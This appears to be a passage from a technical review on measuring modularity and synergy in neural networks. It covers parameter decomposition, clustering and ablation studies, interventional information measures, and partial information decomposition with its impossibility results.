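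The method was hard to scale up and sensitive to its settings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called VPD and applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-1 subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

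VPD also tests more strictly whether a subcomponent is unnecessary on an input. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing them all at once leaves the output unchanged, so that test would miss their individual effects. Removing each with a probability of one half, as an earlier successor to APD does in a more graded form, typically shifts the output by about 0.16. Removing only those that push upward shifts it by 5. VPD searches for such worst cases during training, so that the remaining subcomponents have to account for the output no matter which of the others are removed.

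Bushnaq and colleagues used the subcomponents, which they report are highly interpretable, to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. In attention layers, the subcomponents typically span several heads. This is a problem for graphs that treat each head as a node, because one mechanism may be spread over several nodes and one node may take part in several mechanisms.

Parameter decomposition frees researchers from choosing between neurons, heads and directions, and from forcing each neuron into one group, but they must choose a dataset, a measure of complexity, the balance between the penalties, and how much change in the output is acceptable. Grouping the subcomponents into larger components takes another procedure with its own setting. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used this procedure because the subcomponents usually made sense on their own, so their results are mainly evidence about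 the network's smallest parts and provide less evidence about how those parts group into modules.

The method also depends on networks being modular to some degree. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise it could not be separated into functional units. They add in a footnote that this also requires accepting that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. The assumption can still be tested in a particular network. If the network's behaviour depended on all its mechanisms at once, no decomposition could reproduce its outputs with only a few components active.

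## Modules defined by activity, ablation and information flow

A large weight has no effect if the neuron it comes from never fires. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a single input between 0 and 1, an incoming weight of 5, a bias of −6 and an outgoing weight of 50. The weighted input plus the bias never exceeds −1, so the neuron's activation is always 0 and the outgoing weight transmits nothing. A graph built from weights still counts both connections. The graph omits biases, so setting the bias to 0 would not change it, but the neuron would then fire on every input above 0. Two networks that behave very differently can therefore have the same Q and n-cut.

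Weights are a poor guide to how much information a neuron transmits, even for neurons that fire. If the next layer responds only to whether a neuron is active, a neuron active on half of all inputs transmits 1 bit per input. One active on 90% of inputs transmits 0.47 bits, and one that is always active transmits none, however large its outgoing weight.

Some researchers therefore compute scores from what a network does when it runs, so they must choose the inputs. This choice matters because a connection can be idle on one dataset and important on another. In the example above, the neuron would fire if the input could reach 2.

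### Upstream and downstream similarity

One approach groups neurons that do similar things, whether or not any weight connects them. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, treated each hidden layer as a graph in which the weight of an edge is the similarity of two neurons. They defined similarity in four ways:

- Covariance (upstream): how far the two activations rise and fall together across inputs.
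- Input sensitivity (upstream): how far small changes to the same pixels affect both neurons.
- Output sensitivity (downstream): how far small changes to the two neurons shift the network's outputs in the same direction or in opposite directions.
- Loss Hessian (downstream): how much the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the activation of the other.

Upstream measures concern what drives a neuron, and downstream measures concern what it affects. Lange and colleagues averaged each measure over test images and ignored its sign. They used raw and normalized versions of every measure (normalized as a correlation normalizes a covariance), eight in all, and searched for the partition with the highest Q under each. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the raw weights but not the normalized measures.

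The two kinds of similarity can disagree, even in a small network. Suppose a network has two independent, positive inputs, *x* and *y*. Hidden neurons *a* and *b* copy *x*, and *c* and *d* copy *y*. One output is *a* + *c* and the other is *b* − *d*. Upstream similarity groups *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, while downstream similarity groups *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*. Each partition has a Q of 0.5 on the similarities it is based on, which is the maximum for two groups, and −0.5 on the other similarities. Partitioning by the weights does not favor either grouping. The eight connections form a ring, and four splits of the ring tie for the lowest n-cut, two matching each grouping.

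Real networks show a similar disagreement. Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST digits with various kinds and amounts of regularization, and kept the 249 that reached 80 percent accuracy. Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belong together, as did downstream measures, but the two groups agreed little with each other. The same pattern appeared in wider and deeper networks.

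Near-ties in Q could have produced this result, so Lange and colleagues scored each measure's best partition on the similarities from every other measure and found the same pattern. They also found that the downstream measures already agreed with one another in untrained networks, so much of that agreement does not come from learning. The upstream measures agreed only after training, which also brought the two families slightly closer together.

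In these networks, a claim that 20 particular neurons form a module therefore depends on the tool used, unless it specifies the kind of similarity. Lange and colleagues caution that MNIST may not have a meaningful modular solution, and think the two families could agree more closely in larger models with more structured tasks.

The level of Q was also hard to interpret. Dropout raised Q more than L1 or L2 regularization did, especially under upstream measures, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed. They concluded that dropout makes groups of neurons behave like near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can take over when another is switched off.

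Duplicating neurons can raise Q without changing what a network computes. Suppose a layer has four neurons and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. No partition has a Q above 0. Duplicating each neuron and halving the outgoing weights leaves the output the same, but grouping each neuron with its copy now gives a Q of 0.375. Lange and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also explain why dropout made the networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. Qian and colleagues give a different explanation, in which noise that grows with activation discourages a network from mixing separate functions.

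The method still depends on treating neurons as the units and on what counts as high similarity. Lange and colleagues say it is not obvious that Q's random-graph baseline suits neurons with similar functions.

### Ablating clusters

Another approach is to take clusters from a graph and test whether they matter to the network. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) reports that image classifiers are often highly clusterable and locally specialized, meaning that distinct groups of neurons perform subtasks. The figures below come from *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, by largely the same team.

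The researchers built graphs from the weights or from correlations between activations, and used spectral clustering to divide each graph into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet models. They split each cluster by layer into subclusters. They ablated one subcluster at a time, by setting all weights into and out of its neurons to zero, and recorded the loss of accuracy, which they call importance. For comparison, they ablated 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

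They summarized the comparison in two ways. The Fisher statistic depends only on ranks. A subcluster that is more important than all 19 random groups gets a rank of *p* = 0.025, and one that is less important than all of them gets 0.975. The statistic is the average of −ln *p* over the network's subclusters, and its chance value is 0.98. The effect measure is the average of

2*x*/(*x* + *μ*)

where *x* is the accuracy lost by ablating the subcluster and *μ* is the average loss for the random groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.2 means that a subcluster is 1.5 times as important as a random group.

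The table shows the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network. "Class range" is the difference between the largest and smallest drops in per-class performance after an ablation. It should be large if a subcluster is specialized for particular classes.

| Network and data | Importance: Fisher statistic | Importance: effect measure | Class range: Fisher statistic | Class range: effect measure |
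|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

The Fisher statistic for importance is above chance in all five rows, but the average effect is above 1 in only two. In the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, a typical subcluster was about half as important as a random group. Both results can hold because high ranks raise the Fisher statistic much more than low ranks reduce it. A subcluster that is more important than all 19 random groups contributes 3.69 to the average, and one that is less important than all of them contributes 0.03. If half the subclusters were of each kind, the statistic would be 1.86.

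The clustering therefore finds some groups that matter unusually much and others that matter unusually little. The researchers count this as a positive result, and it is one if the aim is to find groups worth studying. It is weaker evidence that the whole partition divides the network into working parts.

The clusters do not seem to specialize in classes. In every row of the table, ablating a typical subcluster affected the classes more evenly than ablating a random group did. The researchers conclude that the clusters are instead coherent with respect to input features. To test this, they generated an image to excite a whole subcluster as strongly as possible and measured how strongly the subcluster responded. In VGG-16, subclusters found from weights scored slightly above random groups, with an effect measure of 1.04.

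In the CIFAR-10 networks, the same test gave 0.87 for clusters found from weights and 1.33 for clusters found from activity. The test favors clusters found from activity because it also uses activity, and neurons with correlated activations should be easy to excite with one image.

The results were clearer on a task with known parts, the "diff" task of Filan and colleagues, which places two digits side by side. The researchers trained MLPs on this task and mapped which pixels the first-layer clusters respond to. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, more clearly than random groups did, a pattern the researchers could not have found from the n-cut alone.

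Redundancy is a problem for ablation too. If eight neurons form four pairs of copies, ablating both members of a pair removes a function, while ablating two neurons at random usually leaves a working copy of everything. A cluster of copies will therefore look important even if it does nothing more complicated than a single neuron. The researchers doubt that copies explain all their results. Clustering by correlated activity should group more copies together than clustering by weights, yet the resulting clusters were not reliably more important.

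In the CIFAR-10 networks, using 8 clusters instead of 16 raised the Fisher statistic for importance from 1.50 to 1.85 and the effect measure from 0.68 to 0.91, but did not change either conclusion. Replacing activations with their averages instead of cutting the weights could give different losses, and so could using a different test set. The random groups match the clusters in size and layer, but not in properties such as the total weight attached to their neurons.

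These tests also do not measure how strongly the clusters interact, which near-decomposability requires as well.

### Ducks, shadows and interventions

Mutual information looks like a natural way to measure how much two parts of a network interact. For parts *B* and *C*, it is

Σ *P*(*b*, *c*) log<sub>2</sub> [ *P*(*b*, *c*) / (*P*(*b*) *P*(*c*)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values that *B* and *C* can take. One could record activations on the training data, compute this quantity and look for parts that share few bits. The trouble is that parts can share information without exchanging any.

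A network could count the ducks and the shadows in a picture using two tracks with no connection between them. The counts would still be correlated, because ducks cast shadows. In a simplified version, each track outputs only whether its object is present, half the pictures contain a duck, half contain a shadow, and the two outputs match in 90 percent of pictures. Their mutual information is then 0.53 bits, which comes from the correlation between ducks and shadows in the pictures, since nothing passes from one track to the other.

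In an ordinary network, subtracting the information that two parts both get from the input always leaves a score of zero. The input determines every activation, so once it is known, no part can add information about another. This correction does not help, because the score is zero even when one part uses another's output. For example, if *B* divides a number by three and *C* adds the quotient to the original number, *C* uses *B*'s output, even though the quotient can be calculated from the original number.

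An informal proposal from 2022 replaces observation with intervention. The network first runs on the training data as usual, to establish how often *B* takes each value. It then runs on the same data again, but with *B* set to values drawn from those frequencies without regard to the input. The exchange from *B* to *C* is

Σ *P*(*b*) *P*(*c* | do(*b*)) log<sub>2</sub> [ *P*(*c* | do(*b*)) / *P*(*c*) ]

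where do(*b*) means that somebody has set *B* to *b*. Changing the duck track leaves the shadow track as it was, so the exchange is zero.

The table compares the measures on three cases. In the second and third, the input is a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, and *B* copies it.

| Case | Mutual information | Mutual information given the input | Interventional measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate duck and shadow tracks | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
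| *C* copies *B* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *C* reports whether *B* differs from the input | 0 | 0 | Infinite or 0 |

In the last case, the result depends on which run *P*(*c*) comes from. In the ordinary run, *B* never differs from the input, so *C* always outputs 0. Under intervention, *C* outputs 1 half the time. If *P*(*c*) comes from the ordinary run, as the formula suggests, the measure is infinite, because *C* takes a value under intervention that it otherwise never takes. If *P*(*c*) comes from the run with interventions, the measure is zero, because the value of *B* alone gives no information about *C*. The dependence of *C* on *B* appears only when *B* is combined with the input, which is an example of synergy.

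The formula covers one pair of parts, so a modularity score needs a further step. The proposal is to measure the exchange across every division of the network into two modules and take the division with the least exchange as the real one. The score is the average exchange over all divisions, divided by this minimum. If the average is 6 bits and the minimum is 1.5 bits, the score is 4.

Even 64 neurons can be divided into two groups in about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways, too many to try them all. The proposers suggest estimating the average from a sample of divisions and searching for the minimum with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. A measure that needs less compute, perhaps even one based on weights, could guide most of the search, with the interventional measure computed occasionally as a check.

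Very small modules need special treatment because splitting off one neuron that never fires gives an exchange of zero and an infinite score. Filan and colleagues similarly got n-cuts near zero from tiny fragments. The proposers want to weight the exchange to correct for small modules but do not say how. They were least sure about which values to give *B*. Drawing them as often as they normally occur keeps each value realistic, but combines it with inputs that would never have produced it. Making small changes to *B* instead, or swapping in values only from similar inputs, might give a different amount of exchange.

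The proposers also left open how many modules to look for and how to handle modules that span several layers and send information both ways. They planned to sort activations into about ten bins, which brings back the estimation problem. They later doubted that neurons were the right units and considered subspaces of activation space instead. They had no proof that the formula was right and had tried it only in a thought experiment with coin tosses. The formula is best seen as a component for a future score. Whether choosing the best division would make that score independent of the analyst is a separate question.

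### Does separate wiring produce separate functions?

Measures of activity and function make it possible to test what a structural score predicts. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules of equal size. Every neuron in a module connects to every other neuron in it, and a fraction *p* of the possible connections runs between the modules in each direction. The Q of this division is

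Q = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*)

which rises from 0, when every possible connection exists, towards 0.5 as the connections between modules disappear. In the main experiment, each module receives an image of a different digit. The network must return one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. Each module can therefore recognize its own digit and tell the other only whether it is odd or even, which takes a single bit.

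Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- Probing: they trained a small extra network to read each digit from one module's activity.
- Ablation: they trained a readout on both modules together, removed one module and recorded which digit became harder to identify.
- Correlation: they checked whether a module's activity stays more similar when one digit is fixed and the other varies.

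Each measure compares a module's link to one digit with its link to the other. For example, if a probe identifies a module's own digit 91 percent of the time and the other digit 19 percent of the time, and guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, the scores rescaled for chance are 0.9 and 0.1, and the module's specialization is 0.8.

Specialization was weak even in networks with a Q above 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), gives more exact thresholds for modules of 100 neurons. On two of its three measures, specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49. On the third, based on the weights most useful for recognizing each digit, it rose gradually and became substantial at about 0.4. Networks with a Q of 0.35 showed little or no specialization on any measure.

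The thresholds seem less strange when converted to numbers of connections. In modules of 100 neurons, a Q of 0.35 leaves about 1,800 connections in each direction, and even a Q of 0.49 leaves about 100. The task needs only one bit to pass between the modules. Q depends on the fraction of possible connections, so a Q of 0.49 would leave about 6 connections in each direction between modules of 25 neurons, the size used in the 2025 experiment. Q also ignores the strength of each connection here. A high Q therefore does not guarantee that little information passes between the modules, as Simon's argument about weak interaction would require.

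Béna and Goodman then varied the conditions and found that specialization required digits that were close to independent, because a module with information about one of two correlated digits also has some information about the other. Specialization was stronger when resources were scarce. If each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between modules mattered most. If both modules received both digits, the size of the modules mattered most, and they specialized when one module was too small to recognize both. A narrow layer before the output and a shared output also increased specialization.

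When each module had its own output, the network used the answer of the more confident module, and often one module ended up providing most of the answers. That module needed information about both digits, so it scored low on specialization. Béna and Goodman note that having one module decide while the other supplies context is arguably also a division of labour, but their measures detect only a division by digit.

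Specialization also changed while a network processed a single pair of images. In densely linked networks, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the digits appeared at random times, a module that had not yet received its own digit began to specialize in the other one. A score computed only at the final step would not show these changes, so researchers also have to choose when to measure.

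The networks were small, and Béna and Goodman note that a task requiring more than one bit of communication might give a different pattern. The result still refutes the general claim that a high Q implies separate functions. It is also unsafe to infer a high Q from separate functions, since Béna and Goodman cite work in which functions emerge without modular structure, and their own measures cover only the two modules they built.

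Like the later version of the study by Golechha and colleagues, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability during training did not give modules meaningful roles. It also reports that accuracy fell. Its alternative method rewards a network for using only a few groups of neurons on each input and different groups on different inputs. This produced groups whose activity correlates with particular classes, with almost no loss of accuracy.

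In recurrent networks, *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) penalized the information shared by two groups of neurons chosen in advance. The groups specialized in function first, and their wiring separated afterwards. Without the penalty, neurons responded to mixtures of the two items in a memory task, although the task had two independent channels.

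## Synergy and partial information decomposition

Scores that compare units two at a time can miss synergy. For example, the interventional measure can miss it when a unit computes whether two bits differ. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition (PID) to measure synergy. PID splits the information that several sources carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic terms. In a neural network, the sources might be neurons in a hidden layer and the target might be the network's answer.

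High synergy would suggest an integrated system, because synergy is information that several neurons carry together and no single neuron carries alone. But the amount of synergy depends on the choice of redundancy function, the formula for the information that the neurons share. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 proposed functions in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* and find no consensus on which is best.

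### Three equations and four unknowns

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

H(*T*) = −Σ *P*(*t*) log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*t*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair choice among four options has 2. In terms of entropy, the mutual information between a source *X* and a target *T* is

I(*X*; *T*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *X*)

where H(*T* | *X*) is the average uncertainty about *T* that remains when somebody knows *X*. We can also treat two sources as one and compute I(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *T*), the information they carry together.

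Williams and Beer divide this joint information into four terms. The redundancy *R* is information that either source provides on its own. The unique information *U*<sub>1</sub> comes only from the first source, and *U*<sub>2</sub> only from the second. The synergy *S* is available only from both sources together. These terms have to satisfy three equations:

I(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *T*) = *R* + *U*<sub>1</sub>

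I(*X*<sub>2</sub>; *T*) = *R* + *U*<sub>2</sub>

I(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *T*) = *R* + *U*<sub>1</sub> + *U*<sub>2</sub> + *S*

The data determine the left-hand sides, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Given a formula for any one term, the equations determine the other three. Most researchers choose a redundancy function, which gives *R*.

Some facts hold whatever the function. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

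*R* − *S* = I(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *T*) + I(*X*<sub>2</sub>; *T*) − I(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *T*)

This difference is the co-information. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) reports that neuroscientists have widely used it to measure synergy. A value of zero is ambiguous because the sources may have no redundancy and no synergy, or 1 bit of each.

If no term can be negative, *R* is at most the smaller of the two individual informations. Synergy is then at least the joint information minus both individual informations (or zero, if that difference is negative), and at most the joint information minus the larger individual information.

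### XOR with three pairs of sources

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent fair bits and *T* is their XOR. Neither bit alone carries any information about *T*, but together they determine it. The lower and upper limits on synergy are then both 1 bit, so every redundancy function without negative terms gives the same result.

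The result changes if we keep *X*<sub>1</sub> but replace *X*<sub>2</sub> with *X*<sub>1</sub> XOR *X*<sub>2</sub>. The new pair carries the same information as the old one, since taking the XOR of the two new sources gives back *X*<sub>2</sub>. But the second source is now a copy of the target, so it has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy.

A rotation can turn the synergy into redundancy. Suppose the two bits are the activations of two linear units, and we replace them with *X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> − *X*<sub>1</sub>. Apart from a scale factor, this is the 45-degree rotation that raised the low n-cut of the linear network with two separate paths. The sum is 1 exactly when the bits differ, and the difference is 0 exactly when they agree, so each new unit determines *T* on its own.

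| Sources | Redundancy | Unique information | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>1</sub> XOR *X*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> − *X*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The claim that a layer carries 1 bit of synergy about the answer is therefore incomplete without a description of the units the layer was divided into. This matters most for a transformer's residual stream, which has no preferred coordinates.

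A PID is re-encoding invariant if its terms stay the same when someone reversibly relabels the values of a source or the target. Liardi and colleagues found that all 19 functions meet this requirement. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 is one such relabelling, so it leaves a PID unchanged, provided the method of estimating probabilities adjusts to the new scale. It does change a Q or n-cut computed from raw weights. Re-encoding invariance covers only changes within each source separately, not mixing across sources, as in the second and third rows of the table.

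Synergy also depends on the data. If *X*<sub>1</sub> is 0 on 90 percent of inputs instead of half, *T* usually equals *X*<sub>2</sub>. The unique information from *X*<sub>2</sub> is then 0.53 bits and the synergy falls to 0.47 bits, although the network still computes XOR.

### Three redundancy functions

Williams and Beer proposed the first redundancy function, I<sub>min</sub>, together with PID itself. It uses the specific information that a source carries about one value *t* of the target:

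i(*t*; *X*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x* | *t*) log<sub>2</sub> [ *P*(*t* | *x*) / *P*(*t*) ]

A source's specific information about a target value *t* is how much the source reduces the surprise of *t*, averaged over the occasions when *t* occurs. For each *t*, I<sub>min</sub> takes the smaller of the two sources' specific informations, then averages these minimums over the target's values.

Their own example has a target with three equally likely values, 0, 1 and 2. The first source is 1 only when *T* is 2, and the second is 1 only when *T* is 1. When *T* is 0, each source rules out one value, which gives log<sub>2</sub>(3/2) = 0.585 bits. When *T* is 1, the second source identifies it (1.585 bits), while the first still rules out only one value (0.585 bits). When *T* is 2, the sources swap roles. The smaller number is 0.585 every time, so the redundancy is 0.585 bits. Each source alone carries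 0.918 bits and the two together carry 1.585, so each has 0.333 bits of unique information and the synergy is also 0.333 bits.

Minimum mutual information, which Barrett introduced for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, is simpler. It sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of I(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *T*) and I(*X*<sub>2</sub>; *T*). This is the largest redundancy possible without negative terms, so the function also gives the largest possible synergy. It never gives unique information to both sources. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) calls it canonical for Gaussian variables and says that it may be inappropriate in general, though it still provides an upper bound on redundancy. With two Gaussian sources and one Gaussian target, I<sub>min</sub> and several other functions agree with it. ReLU activations are not Gaussian, since many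 are exactly zero. Researchers who measured synergy between attention heads in language models nevertheless used this function, so their synergy scores are at the top of the possible range.

Bertschinger and colleagues started from the idea that if the first source has unique information about the target, there should be some decision problem in which someone who sees that source can earn more, on average, than someone who sees only the second. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this as a game in which Alice must be able to prove that her variable holds information the other lacks. Whether such a problem exists depends on how each source relates to the target, not on how the sources relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues assume that the same is true of the amount of unique information.

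Their function considers every joint distribution *Q* that preserves both relationships, and finds the one in which the two sources together carry the least information about the target. The synergy is the information above that minimum:

*S* = I(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *T*) − min<sub>*Q*</sub> I<sub>*Q*</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *T*)

For XOR, each source is independent of the target. A distribution in which all three variables are independent preserves both source-target relationships, and in it the sources carry no information about the target, so the minimum is 0 and the synergy is 1 bit. In the example with three values, the target determines both sources, so only one joint distribution preserves the two relationships. The minimum therefore equals the actual value, and the synergy is 0.

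The table gives the synergy, in bits, for four targets. The sources are independent fair bits for every target except the three-valued one. AND is 1 only if both bits are 1.

| Target | I<sub>min</sub> | Minimum mutual information | Bertschinger and colleagues | Range without negative terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.5 |
| Three values | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 to 0.67 |
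| Copy of both bits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The three functions give the same result for AND because its two sources relate to the target in the same way. All three give 0.31 bits of redundancy, even though the sources are independent. Researchers call this mechanistic redundancy because it comes from how the target depends on the sources, not from a correlation between them.

The three-valued target is more worrying. The same data give zero, one third or two thirds of a bit of synergy depending on the function, and zero and two thirds are the lowest and highest values possible. The choice of function also determines whether this pair of sources or the AND pair has more synergy.

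Unlike mutual information, which is symmetric, synergy also depends on which variable is the target. If *X*<sub>1</sub> is the target and *T* and *X*<sub>2</sub> are the sources, the synergy is zero under any function without negative terms, because *T* alone determines *X*<sub>1</sub>.

### The dispute over copying two bits

Most of the disagreement about redundancy comes from the example in the last row of the table. The target is the pair (*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>), which has four equally likely values. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, and the two together carry 2 bits. The co-information is zero, so redundancy and synergy are equal, but the equations allow them to share any value from 0 to 1 bit.

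When the target is a copy of two independent bits, I<sub>min</sub> gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information, because each source carries 1 bit of specific information about every value of the target. Harder and colleagues (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, argued that I<sub>min</sub> does not capture redundancy satisfactorily, because the two sources provide the same amount of information but about different bits. They proposed the identity property, which requires that if the target is a copy of two sources, the redundancy equals the mutual information between those sources. For independent bits, the redundancy is then 0, each source has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues' function has this property.

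This seems less obviously right when we relabel the target's four values as A, B, C and D. One source then distinguishes A and B from C and D, and the other distinguishes A and C from B and D. Re-encoding invariance requires the same result, but Liardi and colleagues point out that with these labels it is no longer clear which information the sources share.

Another reasonable notion of redundancy gives a value between the two results. Suppose both bits are 0, and one person sees the first while another sees the second. Both know that at least one bit is 0. This shared knowledge rules out one of the four values and raises the probability of the correct one from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log<sub>2</sub>(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The "shared exclusions" function of Makkeh and colleagues measures redundancy this way, so it gives the copy 0.415 bits of redundancy and therefore 0.415 bits of synergy.

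This disagreement matters for neural networks because the next layer is a natural choice of target. If two neurons each pass a separate signal to the next layer, the pair is about as modular as possible, yet its synergy is 1 bit under I<sub>min</sub> and minimum mutual information. That is a serious defect in a measure used to detect integrated systems, and researchers with this purpose have good reason to insist that independent channels have no synergy.

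### More than two sources

Three sources can provide information in more complicated ways. For example, one piece of information might be available either from the first source alone or from the other two together. Williams and Beer assign a term to each possibility. Each term corresponds to a list of the smallest groups of sources that provide the information, so no group on the list contains another.

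They arranged these lists in a lattice, an ordering in which the redundancy at each position includes all the terms below it. To find a term, we compute the redundancy at its position and subtract every term below it. Finn and Lizier (2018) emphasise in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* that the lattice doesn't supply the redundancies. A redundancy function is therefore still necessary.

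| Sources | Equations | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

There is one equation for each nonempty group of sources, so the number of equations roughly doubles with each new source. The number of terms grows much faster, because each term corresponds to a collection of groups. The equations leave one number for the redundancy function to determine when there are two sources, but 7,548 when there are five, so the results then depend almost entirely on the function.

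Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. Researchers instead compute only the terms they care about, use a coarser decomposition, average over small subsets such as pairs or triples, or compute a summary such as the O-information, which gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. Averaging over pairs can miss synergy among three or more variables. For example, if the target is 1 when an odd number of three independent fair bits are 1, no pair carries any information about it. Every pairwise PID is zero, although the three bits together determine the target.

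### Which requirements conflict

One might hope that somebody will eventually find a redundancy function that everyone can accept. Several theorems limit that hope. They involve re-encoding invariance and three other requirements:

- Non-negativity: no term is below zero.
- Independent identity: if the target is a copy of two independent sources, their redundancy is zero.
- Target chain rule: the redundancy about a target with two components equals the redundancy about the first component, plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known.

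Mutual information obeys a chain rule of the same form, and it is never negative.

The best-known theorem comes from *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh et al., 2014), which proved that no function satisfies non-negativity, the identity property and the axioms of Williams and Beer. Those axioms require that redundancy does not depend on the order of the sources, never increases when a source is added, and, for a single source, equals its mutual information with the target. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh et al., 2025) tightened the result by showing that non-negativity, independent identity and re-encoding invariance conflict whenever there are three or more sources. The 2014 proof had used re-encoding invariance without stating it.

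The proof uses three sources, two independent fair bits and their XOR, and a target that consists of all three. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, but the target contains only 2 bits, so without negative terms at least two of the sources must share some information about it. Any two of the sources are independent and determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of those two. Re-encoding invariance and independent identity therefore require every pair to have zero redundancy, which contradicts the requirement that at least two sources share information.

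The conflict requires at least three sources. With two, the function of Bertschinger and colleagues satisfies all three requirements.

The main theorem of Matthias and colleagues applies even to two sources. It shows that non-negativity, the target chain rule and re-encoding invariance cannot all hold. The sources *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are again independent fair bits, and the target has two components, *X*<sub>1</sub> and the XOR of both sources. The chain rule lets us add up the redundancy in either order:

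1. Start with *X*<sub>1</sub>. The second source knows nothing about it, so the redundancy is 0. Once we know *X*<sub>1</sub>, the first source has nothing left to tell us about the XOR, so the redundancy is 0 again. The total is 0.
2. Start with the XOR. Neither source alone knows anything about it, so the redundancy is 0. Once we know the XOR, each source determines the other, so both determine *X*<sub>1</sub> and share the whole bit. The total is 1.

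The two targets differ only in the order of their components, which is a relabelling, so the totals should be equal.

The proof uses only very weak versions of the requirements. Re-encoding invariance has to hold only for swapping the two components of the target. Non-negativity is used only to show that a source with no information about the target shares none, and that two sources which each determine the target share all the information about it. Any two of the three requirements are compatible, so dropping any one resolves the conflict. Liardi and colleagues independently proved a closely related result, that the chain rule conflicts with the axioms of Williams and Beer.

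This theorem matters in practice when the target is a whole layer or several outputs. If a function does not satisfy the chain rule, analysing two outputs one after the other can give a total that depends on their order, and neither total may match the result of analysing both together.

### Terms that do not add up

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, interpret the three-source example differently. They require a decomposition to be consistent between subsystems, so that the terms for two sources agree with the terms for three. In the XOR example, each of the target's three bits is available either from one source or from the other two together. This suggests three terms of 1 bit each, but the total information is only 2 bits. Liardi and colleagues point out that a version of this argument tacitly assumes non-negativity. If negative terms are allowed,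 a term of −1 bit elsewhere can bring the sum back to 2, so at this stage the argument restates the theorem of Rauh and colleagues.

In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026), the same researchers go further and trace the problem to the lattice itself. They show that with three or more sources, two systems can have identical terms but different amounts of total information. They avoid redundancy functions by using systems in which each group of sources can recover a given piece of information either completely or not at all.

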